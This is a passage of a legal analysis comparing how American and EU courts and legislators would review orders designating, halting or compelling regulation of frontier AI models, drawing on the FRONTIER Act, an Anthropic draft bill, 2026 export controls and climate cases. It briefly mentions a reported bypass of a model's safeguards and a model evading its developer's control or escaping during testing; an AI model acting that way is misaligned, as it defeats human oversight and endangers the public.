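The Commission would answer with the precautionary principle, which lets EU institutions restrict something that may be dangerous before scientists have established how dangerous it is. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99, 2002), the EU had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. The EU feared that bacteria would become resistant and the resistance would spread to human infections. Its own scientific committee had advised that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health.

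The court upheld the ban anyway. It held that the institutions could act before the risk was fully apparent, but that they needed a scientific risk assessment and could not act on a purely hypothetical risk. They could reject the committee's advice if they gave reasons of at least the same scientific quality.

*Bayer CropScience v Commission* (C-499/18 P, 2021) extended this reasoning to pesticides that may harm bees. The Commission had restricted the pesticides after a scientific review found some risks and many gaps in the data. Bayer argued that the evidence was too uncertain. The Court of Justice dismissed its appeal and held that the Commission did not need an exhaustive assessment before acting. The Commission must still assess the costs and benefits of precautionary restrictions. In 2018 the General Court annulled most of its restrictions on another pesticide, fipronil, because it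 had not done so.

Model B's developer would argue that the AI Act's drafters already decided how cautious to be when they required the Commission to establish that a model below the threshold is equivalent. On this view, uncertainty about what a model might do could justify caution, but uncertainty about whether it matches its rivals means the Commission has not proved its case. This is a good argument, and no court appears to have answered it.

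### Model B in Luxembourg

The closest precedents come from the Digital Markets Act, which imposes special duties on companies it calls gatekeepers. Like the AI Act, it presumes that a company above certain numerical thresholds qualifies and lets the Commission designate others after an investigation. In *ByteDance v Commission* (T-1077/23, 2024), a case about TikTok, the General Court expected a company above the thresholds to produce evidence that clearly called the presumption into question. For a company below them, the Commission has to show that it qualifies. The Commission did this in April 2024 for Apple's iPad operating system, which had too few end users to meet the threshold but eleven times the required number of business users.

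Companies have had mixed results challenging the EU's digital competition rules in court. According to Digital Journal's *Apple loses challenge against EU digital competition rules* (2026), Apple failed in July to overturn the application of the rules to its iPhone operating system and App Store. A month earlier, the General Court had annulled the designation of Facebook Marketplace. According to Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026), the Commission had already withdrawn that designation a year before, so the ruling made little difference to Meta.

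The Commission could strengthen its case on Model B by relying on the model's reach as well as its hacking scores. The AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. If Model B had that many, the developer would have to challenge both grounds.

The table sets out how each court would probably respond to different weaknesses in the designation.

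| Weakness in the decision | American court | EU court |
|---|---|---|
| **The regulator misread "equivalent"** | Sets the decision aside | Annuls the decision |
| **It ignored the university's study** | Sends the decision back | Annuls the decision |
| **It never showed the developer Harbour Labs' report** | Probably upholds the decision, unless the law requires a hearing | Annuls the decision if the developer's comments might have changed it |
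| **It showed a plausible danger but could not say how likely it was** | Upholds the decision under wording like the lead law's, but probably not under wording like the workplace law's | Probably upholds the decision if a scientific assessment supports it |
| **It answered every objection, but experts still disagree** | Upholds the decision | Upholds the decision |

The courts differ most over the missing report. The same regulator with the same evidence could win in Washington but lose in Luxembourg because it didn't show the developer the report. A careful regulator would send the developer the report and allow a few weeks for comments, which takes little effort and also produces a better record for an American judge.

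Winning in court might not help the developer much. The Marketplace judgment came nearly three years after the Commission's designation in September 2023, and Model B would be obsolete after a wait that long. Even if the court annulled the designation, the Commission could designate the model again with better reasons. The developer may do better to ask for a reassessment under Article 52, which it can do six months after the designation if it has new, detailed and objective reasons. Because the test compares Model B with the most advanced models, every stronger model that a competitor releases gives the developer a new reason.

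### AI Act cases in the EU courts

As far as public reporting shows, by early December 2026 nobody had challenged a designation under the AI Act, and no EU court had ruled on the act's rules for general-purpose models. *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) identifies two cases that invoke the act. In both, a Bulgarian court asked the Court of Justice for guidance.

The telecoms company Yettel Bulgaria sued a customer over unpaid bills. The customer replied that an automated system had calculated the charges and that Article 86 of the AI Act entitled him to an explanation. *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) lists 17 questions from the Sofia court hearing the case. In one, the court asks whether a judge may demand "the black box data, the source code and the algorithm" behind an automated decision. A ruling that judges may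 do so would help plaintiffs in many other disputes. But Article 86 covers only certain high-risk systems, and the act's list of them does not include telephone billing. The article also did not yet apply when the court sent its questions.

Case C-245/25 arose from an insurance dispute. PAI, an online platform that tracks AI law, says the Bulgarian court is asking whether software used in expert reports is a high-risk system and whether evidence produced with the help of AI is admissible. Smith thinks neither case can yet succeed on Article 86. As far as public reporting shows, the Court had not decided either case by early December.

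Other cases involving AI companies concern different laws. Pliauškaitė's *Notes from the IAPP Europe* reports that in November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the Court of Justice, concluded that chatbots may infringe press publishers' rights when they use online articles to answer questions. His opinion does not bind the Court. *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) records a suit by X.AI Holdings, xAI's parent company, to annul a Commission decision and the fines it imposed. Press reports link that suit to the social network X and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

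## Choosing between agency orders and court orders

A ruling on Model B's designation might take years, and the model would stay on sale in the meantime. A government that thinks a model could help someone release a pathogen next week needs a faster power. Legislators who create one must decide whether an agency can halt the model and leave the developer to challenge the order afterwards, or must persuade a judge first.

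American law already uses both agency orders and court orders. A federal inspector who finds an imminent danger in a mine can order the miners out immediately, and the company can contest the order later. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has to ask a federal court to act against an imminently hazardous product. The government sued over all-terrain vehicles in 1987, and the distributors agreed to consent decrees the next year.

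### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced an agency-first bill on 23 July 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Obernolte's office, 2026). The bill was still before a House committee in September.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". "Imminent" means present or impending, and the bill defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, with a threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

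Suppose the act were in force and the Secretary learned that the hypothetical developer's Model A could shut down hospital networks. On 1 March he serves a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and takes effect at once. He must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but he can skip this if the danger is too immediate. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing he must disclose everything he relied on and show "adequate evidence" for the order. The bill does not define that phrase, but in federal contracting it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a low bar.

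If the developer asks for its hearing on 11 March, the Secretary has until 10 April to decide, and the provisional order expires by 15 April. To keep the model off the market, he must issue a final order with a full written finding. A final order lasts 90 days, and he can renew it only by making a new finding.

The bill bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final order exists. The developer can then sue, but only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court must set a schedule within ten days. The order stays in force unless the judge suspends it, and the judge applies the same "arbitrary and capricious" standard as in *State Farm*. Model A's developer would probably not get a court hearing until late April, about eight weeks after the halt.

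If the Secretary let the provisional order expire without issuing a final order, no court could review it on ordinary grounds. He could not repeat the order on the same facts, but a developer can lose its lead over competitors during a 45-day halt.

The bill preserves only constitutional claims that "this section, or the structure or authority of the Secretary" violates the Constitution. That exception does not cover a developer's claim that a particular order punished it for criticising the president. A judge might hear such a claim anyway, because in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) the Supreme Court required Congress to speak clearly before it closes the courts to constitutional claims. The Court allowed a CIA employee, dismissed after he disclosed that he was gay, to bring constitutional claims although the statute ruled out ordinary review.

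Health secretaries have had a similar emergency power over medicines since 1962 and appear to have used it once. In 1977 Joseph Califano suspended phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of lactic acid. Doctors sued, and a judge on the same Washington court refused to lift the suspension. But Califano had evidence that the drug had killed patients, while an AI regulator would usually have to act before any deaths occurred.

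The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Commerce could raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it. The bill would therefore not cover Model B, which was trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, however dangerous it proved. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill leaves the initial release decision to the developer, which would weigh the benefits and risks of its own product.

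### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had been circulating a competing draft in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the harm threshold is much the same. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Commerce would have to ask the district court in Washington for an order to halt a model, and no other federal agency or official could suspend one.

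According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the draft would give the judge unusual instructions. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode complained that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model alone.

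That omission may matter less than it seems. A judge who had just found an imminent risk of 50 deaths would be unlikely to ignore that risk when weighing the developer's losses, though the developer's lawyers would argue that Congress had deliberately listed only one kind of harm. The proof Commerce would need is a bigger obstacle. According to Calvin, whose account is reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, the department would have to explain in detail why nothing short of a halt would prevent the catastrophe. If nobody has yet observed the danger, ruling out every alternative could be harder than showing that the danger exists.

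The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about advanced AI, agreed. They have a point, because the FRONTIER Act would leave states free to enforce general laws, such as public nuisance, against developers, while under Anthropic's draft, Florida and the nonprofits in San Francisco would probably have to drop their requests for a freeze.

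Charlie Bullock, of the think tank Institute for Law & AI, was more favourable, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and crediting Anthropic with proposing more than other developers had. He still thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns and on rulemaking, which the draft barely allows. But he could see why someone who took safety seriously might want to limit both powers, since a president with a grudge against one developer would find them the easiest to abuse. He was more critical of the draft's approach to evaluators, who would not need a government licence. He expected them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price.

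Anthropic has promised to revise only part of the draft. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the company admitted its wording on state laws was "not precise enough". Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints, but he does not seem to have offered to drop the requirement for a court order.

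### The letters to Governor Newsom

Anthropic proposed a similar design to California on 15 October, the day before the leak. Newsom had signed an executive order in September setting up a working group and giving it two months to suggest how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. One of its questions was whether developers must be able to switch their models off.

In its letter, Anthropic proposed that independent evaluators report serious risks to the attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model if he saw a near-term risk of catastrophic harm. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* that the pause could cover release, internal use or further development. Developers would pay for the auditors through a state-run fund, which partly addresses Bullock's worry about audits competing on price. Anthropic agreed that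 every leading company should be able to shut its models down quickly, but warned that a law dealing only with shutdowns could give false comfort. It wanted to add narrower measures, such as cutting off one agent or one customer.

If Congress had passed the leaked federal draft, a California court could not have issued the order that Anthropic recommended in its letter to Newsom.

In a letter to the governor on 20 October, OpenAI supported shutdown controls and auditors based inside the companies, but did not back court orders to block risky models. California judges can already issue injunctions under the Unfair Competition Law, so OpenAI could face one without any new legislation. An express power to seek these orders would still help the attorney general, who would no longer have to make a safety lawsuit fit a consumer law. The working group's advice was due in November, but the group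 does not appear to have published any by early December.

### Two models go offline in June

The Trump administration halted two models in 2026 without either bill. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, its most capable models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

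The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it impose interim controls on emerging technologies by letter (HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* gives the section). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter "did not provide specific details" of the national security concern. The government later cited a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, found by a partner that CNN identified as Amazon. Anthropic disputed how serious the method was.

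Anthropic had little prospect of a quick win in court. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the ordinary rules on judicial review, which leaves only constitutional claims and claims that the department plainly exceeded its powers. The second kind rarely succeeds. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese shirt-maker challenged export restrictions the department had imposed over alleged forced labour. The D.C. Circuit refused to block the restrictions because the company had not shown a clear enough violation of the statute.

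Anthropic negotiated instead. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) calls the shutdown commercially costly and notes that neither side explained what had changed technically. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the shutdown was a mistake.

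The FRONTIER Act would have required the department to describe the danger with "reasonable particularity", state the conditions for lifting the order and notify Congress within three days. But it would not have brought in a judge any sooner, because the controls lasted 18 days and a provisional order is exempt from ordinary review for 45. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have needed evidence of an imminent catastrophe from the start, and nothing it has said publicly about the flaw comes close to that.

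The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft are both meant to stop the government from bypassing them. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the Act's procedure as the only way any federal actor could restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk. That limit depends on the government's reason for acting, so officials could try to avoid it by saying that they were controlling exports to foreigners and had never claimed that a catastrophe was imminent. A judge would then have to decide what the real reason was, in a field where courts seldom question the executive. Anthropic's draft bars other agencies from "suspending" a model, but Commerce could reply that a licence requirement for foreign users suspends nothing and that the developer chose to cut off everyone's access.

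### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The second use of executive power began as a contract dispute. Anthropic would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The administration cut the company off from Pentagon work in February, and in March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally labelled it a "supply chain risk". The government normally reserves that label for firms tied to foreign adversaries and had reportedly never applied it publicly to an American company, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

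Anthropic brought two cases because the government had relied on two procurement laws, one of which sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit. In the other case, a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March (Faegre Drinker, *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments*, 2026). She thought the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 8 April a D.C. Circuit panel refused to suspend the measure challenged there. The panel said Anthropic had "not satisfied the stringent requirements" for that relief, and it was reluctant to manage how the military obtains AI during a conflict. The underlying dispute was still unresolved in July.

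These rulings support Bullock's caution about giving the executive a flexible power. If Judge Lin was right, officials used a security law to punish a company they were arguing with. She acted within weeks, without a special statute, so review after the fact can sometimes work quickly. But a case under the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft would go to judges in Washington, with appeals to the D.C. Circuit, which denied Anthropic's interim request.

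The label kept Anthropic out of government contracts but did not stop anyone else from using its models. A judge who reversed it by mistake would have risked a procurement problem. Wrongly reversing an order against a model that may help terrorists could kill people, so judges would probably be slower to intervene.

### Article 93 of the AI Act

In Europe the agency acts first. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission "request" that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Ignoring a request can bring the same fine as breaking the act. To demand measures against a risk, the Commission needs an evaluation that raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, rather than a prediction of 50 deaths. It can restrict a model where that is necessary and appropriate.

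The AI Office can first open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers adequate safeguards, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The developer should normally get at least ten working days to comment before a decision, unless the case is urgent.

A developer that objects can sue in the General Court, but suing does not suspend the decision. The developer has to ask the court's president for a suspension and show that it has a plausible case and would suffer serious, irreparable harm. The president then weighs that harm against the public interest. Lost sales rarely count as irreparable. In February 2024 the president refused to suspend ByteDance's designation as a gatekeeper because the company had not shown that the matter was urgent.

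| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | June 2026 export order | AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who halts the model** | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Commerce Department | European Commission |
| **Danger required** | Imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Same figures, from three listed causes | A national security concern | Systemic risk or a breach of duty; no casualty figure |
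| **First chance of a judge's ruling** | After a final order, up to 45 days later | Before the halt | Rarely, outside constitutional claims | On request, once the Commission has decided |
| **How closely the judge looks** | Checks that the order is reasonable and lawful | Decides every question afresh | Looks for a plain excess of power | Interprets the law, but looks for manifest error on technical questions |

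The Commission's sanction is much weaker than the American one. The hypothetical developer could owe at most $60 million for ignoring an Article 93 request. Under the FRONTIER Act, the maximum penalty of $10 million a day would pass that figure on the seventh day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. Article 93's market restrictions are also poorly suited to a model that never reaches the market, such as one that gets out during internal testing.

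### Speed, error and abuse

A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the defendant if the danger is urgent enough, and the order can last 14 days unless extended. Commerce could seek such an order unless Anthropic's final text ruled it out. Preparing the evidence would be the slow part. Both bills give evaluators up to 72 hours to report an imminent risk to Commerce, but the attack on Hugging Face was over in about two and a half days. Against a danger like that, shortening the reporting deadline would save more time than letting Commerce act without a judge.

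A few days' delay matters more when the possible disaster is larger. If, as assumed earlier, delay costs the invented developer 5 percent of its revenue, a mistaken 45-day halt to Model A would cost it about $12.4 million. Suppose a model has a 3 percent chance of causing $1 billion in damage over those 45 days, spread evenly. Waiting three days for a judge would add about $2 million in expected damage. If the judge caught every mistaken request and granted every sound one, the hearing would be worth the wait as long as at least one request in seven was mistaken.

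If the possible damage rises to $100 billion, the three-day wait for a hearing costs $200 million, so the agency should act first unless nearly all its orders are mistakes. Without that increase, the hearing should come first if an order would take a company's existing products offline, as in June. Losing all revenue for 45 days would cost the invented developer about $247 million, which would justify the three-day wait even if only one request in a hundred was mistaken. These calculations leave out deaths and the losses of hospitals and other customers, and they assume that the judge is always right.

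Agencies have more technical expertise than courts, but the FRONTIER Act makes less use of it than it should. The Secretary must consult a specialist under secretary but can overrule that official. The Secretary needs a technical assessment only after publishing methods for making one, and can issue a provisional order without it. Anthropic's draft has a different problem, because a generalist judge would have to decide alone whether a model is about to cause a catastrophe and could not give extra weight to the views of the people who tested it.

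Secrecy is a weaker argument for leaving judges out, because American judges already read classified material in private. They could do the same with evidence such as a jailbreak that criminals could copy or intelligence that the government will not show the developer. Requiring the government to write down its evidence for a judge would also have helped in June, when it sent Anthropic an order without specifics.

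What the government has to prove matters more than whether an agency or a court acts first. Letting a judge halt a model for two weeks on a reasonable belief that it was dangerous would constrain the government less than requiring an agency to rule out every alternative first. Surveillance law offers a workable compromise. In an emergency, the US attorney general can approve wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent at once, but must apply to a special court within seven days. Similarly, an AI law could let the Commerce Department halt a model immediately, with the order lapsing after seven days unless a judge extended it. The judge could grant a short extension on modest evidence but would need stronger evidence for a longer one. The developer should be able to claim retaliation from the first day. The seven-day limit would have put the June order before a judge by 19 June, 11 days before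 the government withdrew it.

A judge can overrule an administration that halts the wrong model, but can't force it to act if it spares a dangerous model because the developer has friends in the White House. Under either bill, only Commerce could start the process of halting a model, and it would not have to. Under Anthropic's draft, states could not issue their own order instead.

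## Compelling a government to regulate

Under both federal bills, the Secretary of Commerce could decline to act even after learning that Model A might shut down hospital networks. A hospital that wanted to force him would have to sue the government, and American judges rarely order an agency to act. European judges have ordered governments to act on climate change, but they relied on agreed figures that don't yet exist for AI.

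### The narrow American route

The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how federal agencies make decisions, lets a court "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmentalists sued the Bureau of Land Management under that clause for letting off-road vehicles damage land that Congress might one day protect as wilderness. The law required the bureau not to impair the land's suitability for protection, but let it choose how to meet that goal. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because a court can compel only a "discrete agency action" that the law requires. A claim that an agency had failed to carry out a statutory instruction to "ensure that AI is safe" would fail for the same reason.

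An agency's decision not to enforce the law is even better protected from judicial review. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs for lethal injections because the agency had never approved the drugs for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review such refusals. An agency has to choose which violations are worth its money and staff, and judges have no good standard for checking that choice. Congress can rebut the presumption by giving the agency rules on when to enforce the law.

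In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy organisation, asked the Federal Trade Commission to halt new commercial releases of OpenAI's GPT models. The Commission opened an investigation a few months later but ordered no halt. A lawsuit to compel one would almost certainly have failed under *Heckler*.

Even if a statute seems to require enforcement, a plaintiff without standing cannot sue to compel it. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), Texas and Louisiana challenged Biden administration guidance that told immigration officials to focus on arresting security threats and recent border crossers. The states argued that the law said officials "shall" arrest certain people, and they could show that they were spending more on prisons and services. They lost eight to one. The majority opinion held that nobody normally has a legal interest in the government prosecuting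 someone else, but it left open a different result if Congress expressly allowed such suits or an agency abandoned its duties altogether. A state that wanted Commerce to halt Model A would have to fit one of those exceptions.

Asking for a rule works better than asking for enforcement. Any interested person can petition a federal agency to make a rule, and the agency must answer. In 1999 a group of organisations petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit greenhouse gases from new cars, and in 2003 it refused. The Supreme Court overturned the refusal by five votes to four in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). It held that Massachusetts had standing because rising seas were taking its coastline. Courts defer heavily to an agency's refusal, but the agency must give reasons that the statute allows. Under the Clean Air Act, the decision had to depend on whether the gases endangered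 the public. The EPA had relied partly on foreign policy, such as the president's bargaining position with developing countries. An agency acting under a similar AI statute could not reject a petition merely by citing competition with China.

The EPA did not find that the gases were dangerous until December 2009, more than ten years after the petitioners filed. The Trump administration has since moved to undo that finding. The victory also did not give the agency unlimited power, and the Court later rejected the EPA's plan for power plants in *West Virginia v. EPA*. A group that forced an agency to regulate AI under an old law could win its petition and then see the resulting rule struck down.

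Courts sometimes order an agency to act faster. In 2007, two campaign groups petitioned the EPA to ban chlorpyrifos, an insecticide linked to harm to children's brains, from food crops. A federal appeals court ordered the EPA to answer the petition in 2015, and in 2021 gave it 60 days to change or revoke the permitted residues. The court could do so because the law allowed residues only if the EPA found a "reasonable certainty" of no harm, and the EPA could not make that finding. Another appeals court set aside the resulting ban in 2023 because the EPA had not properly considered keeping a few uses. An AI law that similarly barred the release of a model until an agency had found it safe would make inaction much easier to challenge.

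Few petitions on AI have got even that far. In 2020 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, asked the Federal Trade Commission for general rules on AI in commerce, but the commission does not appear to have issued them. In 2023 Public Citizen petitioned the Federal Election Commission for a rule against deceptive AI in campaign advertisements. The agency declined to write one in September 2024, but issued an interpretation confirming that its existing ban on impersonating opponents covers AI. Neither petition was about catastrophic risk, and no federal agency has a frontier AI statute to base a rule on.

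The same rules would apply to the fictional agency that reviews Model B. Congress copied the AI Act's wording, which says the agency "may" designate a model below the threshold, so nobody could force it to. But the AI Act also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk. The American agency would have the same discrete duty, so a judge could order it to publish the list. A safety group could also petition for a rule defining "equivalent", and sue if the agency ignored the petition for years.

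The US Constitution gives people little basis for compelling the government to regulate. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), social workers knew that a father was beating his four-year-old son but did not remove the boy, who suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution generally does not oblige the government to protect people from private violence. In *Juliana v. United States*, 21 young people asked for a federal plan to phase out fossil fuels. An appeals court dismissed the case in 2020 because it thought judges could not design or supervise such a plan, and the suit ended in 2025.

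### The Dutch 25 percent

European plaintiffs can rely on human rights law that requires governments to protect people. Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, sued the Netherlands for planning to cut greenhouse gas emissions by only 20 percent from 1990 levels by 2020. In 2015 a court ordered a cut of at least 25 percent, and the order was upheld on appeal in 2018 and by the Supreme Court of the Netherlands in 2019, according to the Supreme Court's *Dutch State to reduce greenhouse gas emissions by 25%*.

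Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protect life and private and family life, and require a state to take reasonable steps against a real and immediate risk to either. The articles contain no percentages, so the judges took the figure from a 2007 report by the UN's climate panel, which showed that developed countries would have to cut emissions by 25 to 40 percent by 2020 to have a good chance of keeping warming below 2°C. Governments had endorsed that range at successive climate conferences. Their resolutions were not binding, but the judges used them as evidence of what the Convention required.

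The state had itself aimed for a 30 percent cut until 2011, and it could not explain why a smaller cut followed by faster ones later would be responsible. The court therefore chose the bottom of the range, and added that judges should set such a minimum only in clear-cut cases. It rejected the argument that Dutch emissions were too small to matter, because every tonne uses up part of the amount the world can still emit.

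Dutch courts cannot order parliament to pass a law with particular contents, so the government could choose how to reach the 25 percent target. International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)* records that the government closed one coal plant in 2019 instead of 2024 and doubled its green-energy subsidies for 2020 to €4 billion. The country met the target in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, but then fell short of it again.

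### Orders without a percentage

Germany's Constitutional Court took a different route in *Neubauer* (2021). Young Germans, among others, challenged a climate law that required a 55 percent emissions cut by 2030 but set no adequate path after that. The court worked from an expert estimate that Germany could emit about 6.7 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020. The law would have left less than one billion of those tonnes for the years after 2030, so the next generation would have had to give up much of its freedom to stay within the limit. The court ruled against the law on that ground, without finding that the state had failed to protect the challengers. It gave parliament until the end of 2022 to set targets for after 2030, and within months parliament had done so and raised the 2030 target to 65 percent.

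In *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, who are especially vulnerable to heatwaves. Switzerland had missed its own 2020 emissions target and had never worked out how much it could still emit. The court held that a state must set its own timetable and targets, show whether it is meeting them, and update them, but it did not impose a figure. The Swiss parliament responded by declaring that the country was already doing enough.

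The Hague District Court (2026) applied that ruling in January to Bonaire, a Caribbean island of about 26,000 people that is part of the Netherlands. Greenpeace had sued on the islanders' behalf. Dutch law had no binding emissions target for 2030 and only told ministers to "strive" for a 55 percent cut. According to the court's summary of the ruling, *Dutch State insufficiently protects Bonaire inhabitants against climate change*, the judges put the chance of reaching even that at less than 5 percent. They gave the state 18 months to write binding targets for the whole economy into national law. They refused to set a national carbon budget, but told the state to disclose the remaining emissions on which it bases its policy.

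The government appealed and asked to delay work until the appeal was decided. On 24 November 2026 an appeal court refused, except for aviation and shipping, which Greenpeace had not included in its claims (Nieuws.nl, *Hof*, 2026). The late July 2027 deadline therefore still stands. The order may be vulnerable on appeal because it requires the state to legislate, whereas the *Urgenda* order required only a result. The district court said it had not ordered any specific legislation, because the state could still choose its own measures.

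### Shell's missing number

Holding a company to a specific emissions target has proved harder. In 2021, in a case brought by the environmental group Milieudefensie, a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its net emissions, including those from its customers' use of its products, by 45 percent between 2019 and 2030. The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) overturned the order. It agreed that Shell had a duty to counter dangerous climate change, but held that a civil court could not set the cut at 45 percent "or any other percentage".

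Most of the dispute was about customers' emissions. The 45 percent figure was too general to apply to one company's sales, according to *No reduction order for Shell on appeal*, an analysis by the law firm Stibbe. Shell already had a 50 percent target for emissions from its own operations and had largely met it. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright adds that the judges thought an order would achieve nothing, because Shell could comply by selling less oil and gas and competitors would sell it instead.

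Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which heard it on 22 May 2026. Its lawyer, Roger Cox, argues in Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Milieudefensie en Shell treffen elkaar bij Hoge Raad voor zitting Klimaatzaak* that disagreement among scientists gives a judge a range to choose from, as in *Urgenda*. That is a fair point if the whole range applies to the defendant, but a weaker one if scientists have never worked out a range for a single company. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that an advisory opinion was due later in 2026 and a decision early in 2027.

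French judges have been more willing to act. In June, a Paris court ruled against another oil company, TotalEnergies, ordering it to account for its customers' emissions (Euronews, *Paris court orders TotalEnergies to account for customers' emissions*, 2026). Milieudefensie says the court rejected the argument that an order would be ineffective (Duurzaam Ondernemen, *'Shell hanteert afleidingsstrategie in cassatie Klimaatzaak'*).

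### What an AI case would lack

If a European group sued its government over AI today, the result would most likely resemble Milieudefensie's 2024 appeal ruling against Shell, in which the court recognised a duty but set no figure for meeting it. The climate orders against states depended on an agreed measure of the harm, a target that the state had accepted and a right to protection. For AI, only the right to protection exists, and only in part.

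Carbon dioxide is unusually easy to measure for legal purposes. A tonne does the same damage wherever it is emitted, governments calculate their emissions by common methods, and scientists can estimate how much warming a given total will cause. AI risk has no such total to divide among countries, because one model could cause a disaster while a thousand others do no harm. The International AI Safety Report, written by experts from many countries since 2025, could help a plaintiff prove that the danger is real, but it does not set a safe level of risk or recommend policies.

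A country's share would also be hard to define. The Netherlands has no leading AI developer, but it licenses exports of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A Dutch judge would have no accepted way to decide whether the state's share meant fewer export licences, more money for testing, or something else.

Governments have not accepted a target either. The Bletchley Declaration contains no figure or deadline. This is a bigger problem than its being non-binding, because *Urgenda* suggests that judges can still use a non-binding text to interpret a right. If governments repeatedly agreed at summits that no one should release a model above a stated level of ability without an outside evaluation, a plaintiff could cite those agreements.

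The right to protection is the strongest part of the case. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people in nearby homes. Experts had warned the authorities two years earlier, and the European Court of Human Rights found that the state had violated the right to life. The claim did not depend on a national methane target, because officials knew about a specific danger and could have removed it. Suppose Harbour Labs had warned the Dutch government that Model A could disable hospital networks, and the government had done nothing for two years. An AI plaintiff would then have a much stronger case than one who claimed that the state has too little AI policy.

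The Dutch government would reply that only the European Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The Bonaire judges rejected a similar argument, holding that a country cannot defend itself against a human rights claim by pointing to how it divides power. But their ruling concerned the division of power within the Kingdom of the Netherlands, and a court might take a different view of powers the country has transferred to the EU.

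*KlimaSeniorinnen* offers a more ambitious argument. If a state must set its own climate targets and report on them, perhaps it must also decide how much AI risk it will tolerate and publish its progress. Judges would then not have to choose a number themselves. But the court developed the rule specifically for climate change, where governments already knew how to calculate their targets.

### What a cap or an incident rate would change

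A compute cap would give judges both a measure and an accepted target, which they might use as they have used limits on air pollution. EU law limited nitrogen dioxide to an annual average of 40 micrograms per cubic metre of air from 2010, and parts of Britain were still above the limit years later. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court ordered the government to produce new plans for meeting it by the end of that year. The judges only had to compare a measurement with a limit and a date, without deciding how dangerous the gas was.

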